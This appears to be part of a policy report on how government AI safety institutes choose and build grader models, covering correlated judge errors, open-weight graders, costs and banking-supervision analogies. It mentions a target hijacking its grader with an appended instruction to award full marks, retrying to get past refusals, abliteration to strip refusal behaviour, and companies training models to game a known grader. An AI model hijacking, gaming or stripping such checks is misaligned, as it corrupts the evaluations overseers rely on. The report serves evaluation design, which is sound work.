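A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, averaging *n* equally accurate graders cuts the variance of the error to 1/*n* of a single grader's. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The panel is then as precise as this number of independent graders:

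*effective number of graders = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Three graders whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.6 count as 3 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.4, independent graders. Each additional grader helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 2 graders | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
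| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Correlated errors weaken a majority vote in the same way. Suppose three graders each miss 20 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, the majority misses 10.4 per cent. If the graders instead give one shared verdict 60 per cent of the time and judge independently otherwise, their errors correlate at 0.6 and the majority misses about 16 per cent.

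*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlated across nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the errors may have been reasonable disagreements. But even where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders.

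Choosing graders from different makers did not make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each family, the remaining seven counted as 1.9 independent graders. Asking the graders to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

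*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger set of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Having the same maker raised that rate by only a few percentage points. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different makers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 open models and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Institutes want capable graders, so they are likely to choose the ones with the most similar errors.

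This similarity also affects grading by a single rival model. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, weaker models got credit for mistakes they shared with that model, and stronger models lost credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A rival's model can therefore score the target too high even when the two come from different model families.

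A different type of grader may not help either. "Decision models" are a cheaper and faster alternative to LLM graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two from different vendors and found that they tended to go wrong in the same places as the LLMs. Possible reasons include shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric and unwritten conventions that human markers follow.

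### Errors that every member shares

A panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Suppose 100 of a target's answers are dangerous, but 30 of them depend on a laboratory step that every grader wrongly considers harmless. The panel will find at most 70, however many members it has. It will also be unanimous about the other 30, so an institute that has people check only disputed answers will miss them.

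A panel's unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine graders agreed completely on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that answers alone do not show whether two models agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because both were trained on the same test questions, or because related training processes gave them the same habits.

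Han and Kim tested how much it helps to add a grader from a second maker, using 23 pairs of models for which the voters had a clear favourite. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so their agreement did not help confirm that a verdict was right. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Comparing Luna with Haiku exposed Luna as a poor grader, but requiring the two to agree left 15 pairs without a verdict. Of the 8 remaining verdicts, 7 were right.

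Outside evidence can catch some of the errors that the models share. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system for panels that check factual claims from memory. The system estimates when a panel is likely to have accepted a false claim and sends those claims to be checked against sources. Regulators could similarly check the laboratory answers against a reference procedure written by experts, or have experts also mark some of the answers the panel passed unanimously.

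### American graders and Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models raise the problem of rivalry between countries as well as companies. When the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying that "American AI dominates". Because the centre is part of his department, a sceptical reader has reason to ask who graded the answers.

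For most of CAISI's capability tests, it doesn't matter who the grader is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used hidden test cases for programming, captured flags for cyber tasks, and multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems with fixed answers. The exception among the current capability tests is FrontierScience, where a model marked short answers to science olympiad problems. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0, each with a standard error of about 3 points. A family preference of the size Awuni and colleagues found could explain that gap. But a grader has little discretion when a problem has one correct short answer, and FrontierScience is only one of the 15 benchmarks behind the overall capability estimate.

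CAISI (2026) also used FrontierScience in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scored 74 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and five points below GPT-5.5. The gap with GPT-5.5 was much wider on PortBench, a programming test graded by hidden test cases, where DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A biased grader therefore can't explain most of CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier.

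Grading matters more in the tests of safeguards. For GLM-5.2, "model graders" decided whether each response to a malicious cyber request or a sensitive biological question was fully compliant. GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests but answered the biological questions more often than the American models did. If the graders were OpenAI or Anthropic models, they were grading responses from their own model families as well as from a Chinese competitor, and a bias toward their own families could have made the American models look safer. GLM-5.2 also scored higher than the American models on a separate measure of how much relevant detail the biology responses contained, so bias is less likely to explain the whole difference.

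Neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation names the graders or gives their error rates, so readers can't tell whether CAISI used an American model, a panel, or an open-weight model from another country.

Political questions are even harder to grade because deciding what counts as misleading takes judgement. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" responses as American models on a set of politically sensitive questions. Three American graders could share assumptions from similar training data, while a Chinese grader might share DeepSeek's omissions. A mixed panel would at least show where the two groups disagree, and people who know the subject could then settle those cases using documented facts.

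### Choosing between them

One rival grader is enough when the rubric is specific, the institute has measured the grader's errors on answers like the target's, and those errors are too small to change the conclusion. If the grader may be off by 3 points and the score is 20 points from the level that would cause concern, a panel would add little.

A panel is worth using when the institute compares several makers' models, or when it has too few human labels to know which grader is best. It can also flag disputed answers for people to check. The cost of computing is seldom the main drawback, as Han and Kim spent only about $157 on roughly 60,000 verdicts. The larger drawbacks are that every extra maker is another company that sees the test material, and that the institute has to measure each added grader's errors. Two or three members are usually enough, because at a correlation of 0.4, going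 from three graders to nine adds the equivalent of less than half an independent grader.

Using a grader from the target's maker is defensible if it is measurably more accurate on that target. Suppose this grader catches 92 per cent of the target's violations and 96 per cent of other companies' models' violations, while a rival's grader catches 80 per cent of any model's violations, and neither raises false alarms. The maker's grader gives the better estimate of how often the target breaks the rules, even though it is more lenient on the target than on other models. The rival's grader is better for comparing the target with another company's model, because it misses the same share of both models' violations. An institute that chooses the maker's grader should publish these error rates and have a rival's model regrade a sample, since readers otherwise have no reason to trust a company's model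 to grade another of its models.

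## Using open-weight models as evaluators

An institute can avoid most of a supplier's control by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself. The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on who measures the gap and how, so they are serious candidates for grading. A model that is behind at doing tasks also may not be behind at grading them.

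### What a download secures

Once an institute has downloaded a model's files, nobody can change or withdraw its copy. The institute can record a *checksum*, a short code that changes if anything in the files does, and use it years later to confirm that the grader is the same. Another institute can download the same files and repeat the grading if it is allowed to see the transcripts.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, lists private hosting as a benefit of open models because no data goes back to the maker. If an institute rents its machines, a cloud company still runs the hardware, and the largest cloud companies make or invest in models that institutes test. Encryption and a careful contract reduce the risk of exposing data to the cloud company, and using government-owned machines removes it.

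The institute also doesn't need the maker's permission to work with dangerous material. Safeguards barely hindered UK AISI's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal. If a grader keeps refusing to read dangerous answers, the institute can try *abliteration*, which finds the internal activity linked to refusals and removes it. This changes the grader, so the institute has to measure its errors again.

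Because the institute has the grader's parameters, it can see the probability the grader assigns to each possible verdict, whereas a closed service may return only the verdict. The institute can then accept a "violation" at 99 per cent and send one at 51 per cent to a person. It can also train the grader further on answers that its own experts have marked.

### What a download leaves

A downloaded open-weight model keeps any bias or backdoor from its developer's training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

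The same report argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of "distilling" Anthropic's models, or training on their outputs. If he is right, an institute that picked Kimi as an independent grader for Claude would be using a model that learned from Claude. The shared habits behind preference leakage could plausibly also lead a model to favor the one it learned from.

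The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are at particular risk of running it in a way that degrades its performance. They may *quantise* it too heavily (store its parameters as less precise numbers to save memory), use software with a bug, or set up its prompt format incorrectly. Overall scores may not reveal the problem, so the Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published ones and investigating any large difference.

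CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It used a quantised version, apparently the one that Z.ai serves, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test. But GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

That check is better suited to a target than to a grader, because a model can answer short exam questions well even if its software cuts off the second half of a long transcript. An institute that hosts its own grader should also plant known violations near the beginning, middle and end of some long transcripts and see whether the grader finds them.

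### How far behind open models are

Recent estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from three to eight months. UK AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones on cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated both cyber and overall capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry used Epoch's separate cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, based on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

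| Source | Open model | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
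| Epoch AI | Best open model at each date | Overall capability | 4 on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall capability | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Overall capability | 6 |

The two institutes' findings differ less than their headline figures do. Both found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a gap of four months. CAISI's eight-month figure was for an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and covered five subjects.

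The choice of tests explains much of the remaining difference. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its own list before seeing results and included tests that developers could not have trained on. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

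CAISI combines its results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so a weakness in one subject can lower a model's overall score even if it does well in the rest. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

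Estimates of how far open-weight models lag also differ in the end date they use. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed without a better open model. An institute that keeps using the same model as its grader therefore accepts that the grader will fall further behind each day.

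The longer estimates seem safer to rely on for grading, because an institute's rubrics and the answers of the models it tests are unfamiliar to the grader, more like a private benchmark than a public one.

### Does a weaker model grade worse?

A grader has an easier job than the target in some respects, because it sees the finished answer, a rubric and perhaps a reference solution. But Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reported a similar correlation and asked whether knowing the answer helps a model judge, or whether strong models are simply better at most things.

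Direct comparisons suggest that large open models grade almost as well as closed ones. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 graders on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, which is similar to grading transcripts. Closed graders did better on average, mainly because small open models lowered the open average. The best open graders scored only slightly below the best closed ones. However, both struggled with the same difficult cases, so adding an open grader to a panel of closed ones may not catch many more errors.

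A stronger model can be a worse grader. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), six models graded translations from English into formal logic, and experts marked a sample. An open Llama model agreed with the experts most, and the newest proprietary models agreed with them least. GPT-5.4 was too strict, giving its own translations 0.634 where Llama gave them 0.856. This shows that an institute can't choose a grader from a capability ranking. The study covered one specialised task and included only one open grader, so it doesn't show that open models grade better in general.

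The evidence is weaker when researchers use closed models as the standard. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compared several sizes of the open Qwen3 model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that open graders are a workable choice for organisations that must keep data on their own systems. But the comparison measured agreement with the two closed graders, so an open grader would have scored higher by repeating their mistakes than by correcting them.

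Small models are much less reliable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open graders with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters, mostly on safety tests. Pairs of graders agreed on only 36 to 53 per cent of about 280,000 responses, and all three agreed on about 22 per cent. The researchers used the majority verdict, but graders that disagree this often are a poor basis for a government's finding.

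A grader can also be consistent and wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment in which two small local graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. This matters especially for open models, because freezing a grader makes it look stable without making it more accurate.

Extra training can make up for a model's smaller size on a narrow task. In the *OSReward* experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to judge computer tasks matched the average closed grader and beat every open model without this training. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces the approach to earlier open graders such as JudgeLM and Prometheus, and cites research finding that trained graders do well in particular settings but cannot generally replace a stronger model such as GPT-4. An institute that uses the same rubric for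 years could benefit from a trained grader, but one that writes a new rubric for each model it evaluates would probably do better with the largest open model it can run.

### Where the models come from

The strongest open models are Chinese, and CAISI has repeatedly criticised such models. In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Given a common jailbreak (a prompt that defeats safeguards), the model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

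Weakness against hijacking matters more for a grader than weakness against jailbreaks, because a grader reads whatever the target has written. A target could end its answer with an instruction to award full marks, and a grader that is easy to hijack might follow it. But the finding doesn't apply to every Chinese model. In CAISI's 2026 tests, none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as American closed models. Jailbreaks are less of a concern when only the institute writes the grader's prompts.

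DeepSeek's record of misleading answers to political questions rules out its models as the only judge of political answers, though it has little bearing on whether they would detect a missing laboratory step. Regulators could use a panel of non-Chinese open models, but its members may disagree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 Scout to score about 23,000 political responses. Depending on the pair, two graders agreed on whether a response was for, against or neutral 61 to 72 per cent of the time. Gemma and Command A agreed on 73 per cent of the responses from open models, but the overall figures imply that they agreed on only about 51 per cent of those from closed models. A panel that works for one group of tested models may therefore not work for another.

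An American institute would also find a Chinese grader hard to defend in public, even if it was accurate. The House Homeland Security Committee complained in its report of 20 November that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo. The table shows some of the results Amazon (2026) published with it. An independent leaderboard supplied the office automation scores, and Amazon ran nearly all the other tests itself.

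| Model | Office automation | Professional work | Science tasks on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 70.0 | 86.2 | 21.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 49.7 | 86.3 | 1.0 |
| Beam | 48.5 | 81.9 | 1.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 45.6 | 88.4 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.0 | 78.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 73.3 | 89.0 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 (Chinese) | 62.2 | 87.4 | 5.7 |
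| Opus 5.5 (closed) | 69.5 | 90.8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 67.9 |

Ergo is the strongest non-Chinese option on most of Amazon's tests, though none of them measures how well a model grades. Most of the models score within a few points of one another on professional work, but the closed models are far ahead on the science tasks.

A non-Chinese model may also have ties to the company under test. OpenAI makes gpt-oss-120b and Google makes Gemma, so neither would be an independent grader for its maker's closed models. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how Claude scores. Mistral is more independent of the American companies, but its model is weaker than Ergo on most of these tests. An institute that tests models from several companies may need two open graders for this reason alone.

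### What it costs to grade 100,000 transcripts

Suppose each transcript and the rubric total 20,000 *tokens* (the word fragments companies charge by), or about 15,000 words, and the grader writes its reasoning and verdict in another 1,000. The whole job then takes 2 billion tokens of input and 100 million of output.

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). For a small closed model, the example uses the GPT-5.4 mini prices that CAISI listed in May 2026. For a large one, it assumes $5 for input and $25 for output.

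To run Ergo itself, the institute needs enough memory for 1.1 trillion parameters, or about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. Eight Nvidia B200 chips have enough. The example assumes a rent of $5 per chip per hour, a combined speed of 10,000 tokens per second, and 40 hours to set up and check the model.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, hosted | 2,000 × $0.75 + 100 × $4.50 | $1,950 |
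| Ergo on Bedrock | 2,000 × $1 + 100 × $3 | $2,300 |
| Large closed model, hosted | 2,000 × $5 + 100 × $25 | $12,500 |
| Ergo on rented chips | (58 + 40 hours) × $40 | About $3,900 |

The speed is the least certain assumption. At half the speed, the rented chips would cost about $6,300, and at twice the speed, about $2,800. Amazon has tuned Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy it will be to run elsewhere at first. The figures leave out the engineers' pay and assume the chips are rented only for the job. Keeping them for a month would cost about $29,000.

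Bedrock is cheaper for a single job, but the institute would be sending its material to Amazon. In this example, it would pay about $1,600 more to keep the transcripts on machines it controls.

Expert labelling costs far more than either option. Reading a 15,000-word transcript takes about an hour, so labelling 500 of them to measure a grader's errors would take an expert about 500 hours. Every method in the table needs these labels, though the same set can be used to check several graders. An institute that can pay for enough labelling to check its grader properly can also afford to run an open-weight model.

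### Which jobs an open model can do now

A large open model is good enough to try as the main grader when the rubric is specific or there is a reference solution, provided the institute has measured its errors on similar answers. It is the obvious choice when a company won't allow answers from its unreleased model onto a rival's servers. A frozen copy is also a good reference for comparisons over several years. If it and a commercial grader score the same transcripts each year, and the commercial grader's scores suddenly diverge from the open model's, the institute has reason to check whether the commercial model has changed.

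An open model can also serve as the backup grader, but the institute should install it before the evaluation starts, because setting up a trillion-parameter model midway would use up much of the available time.

Open-weight models are poor graders of frontier scientific work when there is no reference solution. A grader that can't do the science may accept a fluent mistake or reject a correct method it has never seen, and the newest models being evaluated are the most likely to produce both. Experts should grade these answers themselves or check the verdicts of a stronger closed model.

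Open-weight models also can't yet replace closed models as the most capable attackers. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best models did in about 20. These results may not apply directly to red-teaming, because attacking a network differs from talking a model out of its safeguards, and Moonshot has since released a stronger Kimi. But a weak attacker makes the target look safe, so an institute that uses an open red-teaming model should treat a successful attack as evidence of a weakness without concluding much from a failed one.

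## Building an evaluator inside government

An institute that downloads a model no longer depends on the supplier, but it still depends on how the supplier trained the model. To reduce that dependence, a government has to build more of the evaluator itself. The term "in-house evaluator" can mean four things. An institute may write its own test software but leave the grading to a commercial model. It may *fine-tune* an open-weight model (train it further) on its own examples. It may train a model from scratch. Or it may use no evaluator model, let programs score whatever they can, and have experts mark the rest.

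| Option | Staff | Computing | Data | What the institute controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own software, commercial grader | A few engineers, if they start from free tools | A fee for each answer graded | Questions, rubrics and a sample of marked answers | The test and its records, but not the grader |
| Fine-tuned open-weight grader | Engineers, plus experts to mark answers | Under 100 chip-hours for a mid-sized model | Thousands of marked answers | The grader's version and its last stage of training |
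| Grader trained from scratch | A full model-development team | Millions of chip-hours | Trillions of words | Every stage of training |
| Experts and scoring programs | Specialists in every subject tested | Little beyond running the target | Tasks with checkable answers | The whole judgement |

### What it costs to train a grader

Suppose experts have marked 10,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, and the institute uses them to fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

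*6 × 30 billion parameters × 200 million tokens = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations*

A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish one pass through the data in about 25 hours, so three passes would cost less than $400 at $5 an hour. But at an hour per transcript, one expert would need five years to do the marking. Marking the same number of short answers at five minutes each would take about five months. Fine-tuning therefore makes most sense for short answers, or for a rubric the institute expects to use for years.

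Training a model from scratch needs a supercomputer. Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful AI machine, has 5,448 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. It cost the government £225 million, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. Simon McIntosh-Smith of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing says in ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* that it could train a trillion-parameter language model in weeks. This is plausible, since DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of the same generation. That run would take three weeks on all of Isambard-AI.

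But the 2.8 million hours exclude the experiments before the final run, and DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024. An institute that repeated the training run would have a grader two years behind the frontier. It would also have to take the machine away from everyone else. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that the British start-up Cosine received 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model. That is less than four days of the full machine.

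Even national models often start from a foreign company's work. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* programme describes a "sovereign" Welsh language model that researchers made by further training Nemotron Nano 2, a model from the American chip company NVIDIA. A model trained from scratch would be more independent, but it could still pick up traits from commercial models because text from the web now includes a lot of their output.

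### What governments have built

UK AISI has built the most extensive government evaluation system that is publicly known. Its testing framework, Inspect, has been free to use since May 2024 and now comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026, the institute added an engineering playbook that covers the rest of its system, including how to contain untrusted code, keep records of calls to model providers and host the largest open-weight models. AISI says the system took two years to build. It has also released Inspect Scout and Transect, which help people analyse transcripts, and optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

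AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It uses Isambard-AI for jobs up to large-scale training and fine-tuning, so it could fine-tune a grader, but its list of tools and findings does not include a fine-tuned grader.

Inspect lets the user choose any model as the grader, so owning the software doesn't make the grading independent. In 2025, Inspect's standard scorer for open-ended answers had the target model grade its own unless the user named another model.

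A laboratory may make a government evaluator more independent than software does, because a failed experiment is evidence against a grading model no matter who made it. UK AISI asks models to write instructions for biology experiments, and two grading models score the results from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that an essential component is missing. The institute then had some of the instructions tested in a real laboratory to validate the scores, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

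CAISI has far less money and gets some of its tests from partners such as Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations and training data. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, developed under a joint research agreement with CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, experts curated the questions, and Scale has kept them private so that models can't train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly.

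A partner can have its own conflicts of interest. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. A government that buys a benchmark should therefore ask who owns the company that wrote it, as well as who made the grader. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a newer platform that NIST also has, which tests models on data only NIST provides.

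Other governments have built or bought testing software. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the country's media and technology regulator set up, released a free toolkit called Project Moonshot in 2024, and Japan's institute has published evaluation software. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help for the AI Office, including software for testing agents. It isn't possible to tell from a toolkit or a contract alone whose model does the grading. South Korea's institute may be better placed than most to train its own grader, because it is part of ETRI, a state research body that has trained language models.

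### Letting banks use their own models

Bank supervisors have faced this choice for decades. A bank must fund part of its lending with *capital*, mainly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Riskier loans require more capital. The bank knows its loans better than anyone, but it benefits from making them look safe, much as an AI company benefits from making its model look safe in its own evaluation.

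One approach is to let banks measure their own risks but limit how much they can gain from doing so. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, began allowing banks to use their own models, with supervisors' approval, for trading risks in 1996 and for loans in 2004. For each loan, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default and how much of the loan it would lose if that happened. A formula turns these estimates into *risk-weighted assets*, which determine how much capital the bank needs.

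Supervisors came to distrust the results. In 2013, the Basel Committee compared 32 banks and found that differences in how they modelled the same risks could move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10 per cent. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on German loans to show that banks systematically understated risk even though their models had been approved, and did so more when they had more to gain.

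In 2017 the Committee added an *output floor*. Banks may still use their own models, but they must also calculate their risk with a simpler standard method, and the final figure can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard one:

*risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (72.5% × the standard figure)*

If a bank's own models give €50 billion and the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

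An institute could borrow this idea. If a company's own grader found 10 violations in 1,000 tasks and a simpler government grader found 40, the same floor, 72.5 per cent of the government's count, would make the official count 29. The government's grader would only have to be independent and catch most violations, even if it was no better than the company's. However, a crude grader that raised many false alarms would make a safe model look dangerous, so the institute would have to measure its grader's errors before setting the floor. Bank supervisors negotiated the 72.5 per cent figure as a compromise, and there is no reason to think it would suit AI.

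### The Federal Reserve's own models

The US Federal Reserve took the other approach for its stress tests, which grew out of the loss of confidence in banks in 2008. It imagines a severe recession and uses its own models to project how much capital each large bank would have left. There are 21 component models, covering things such as loan losses, trading losses and revenue. They take data from the banks and project nine quarters ahead. The result sets a *stress capital buffer*, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum:

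*buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends*

A bank that starts at 13 per cent, falls to 9.5 per cent in the imagined recession and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent would have a buffer of 4 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) lists seven principles for these models, the first of which is that their projections must be independent of the banks' own.

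The Fed's example shows that a government can run its own evaluator for years and attach consequences to the results. But the Fed can require banks to hand over data, while most institutes rely on voluntary access. The Fed's models are also much easier to inspect than a language model. They consist largely of equations fitted to past data, so a critic can point to a coefficient and argue that it is wrong, which isn't possible with the billions of parameters in a fine-tuned grader.

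### Secret models and published ones

For years, the Fed described its models only in outline. Banks complained that they couldn't predict their results, and a 2024 lawsuit alleged that the opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). In December 2024 the Fed promised to open the models to public comment. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

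In October 2025 the Fed published its stress-test models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations. It also proposed to seek comment every year on the test scenarios and any material change to the models. It expected outside experts to find improvements, banks to plan better, and the public to have more confidence that the tests were fair. In February 2026 it kept the existing buffers in place until 2027, when it may calculate new ones with models that reflect the feedback, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

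Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the whole package. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he argued that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate and would adjust their balance sheets just for the test. He expected them to object to every assumption that raised their capital requirements and stay silent about those that were too lenient. The annual review would also make it harder to update the models. Some of the changes proposed at the same time would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of that, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue model relied on the banks' own estimates, so banks had a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

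Barr's argument about gaming applies even more strongly to an AI grader. A bank needs time and money to rearrange its assets, but a company with a copy of the grader could score millions of answers during training and reward its model for whatever the grader accepts. This might happen unintentionally if the company used the grader as one of many sources of feedback. An institute should therefore keep the grader's parameters private while it is in use. The institute could still let selected outsiders test the grader under supervision, and publish old versions after retiring them.

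His point about the banks' estimates also applies here. A government grader fine-tuned on examples labeled by a company would learn the company's idea of a violation, and running it on a government supercomputer wouldn't make it more independent of the company.

### Ageing, hidden errors and staff

An in-house grader also goes out of date quickly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assumes that the US government's evaluation suites can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic given how quickly models improve. PhD-level experts scored about 38 per cent on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, and models overtook them in 2024 and were well ahead by 2025. A grader trained to recognise one generation of models' mistakes may miss the subtler mistakes of the next.

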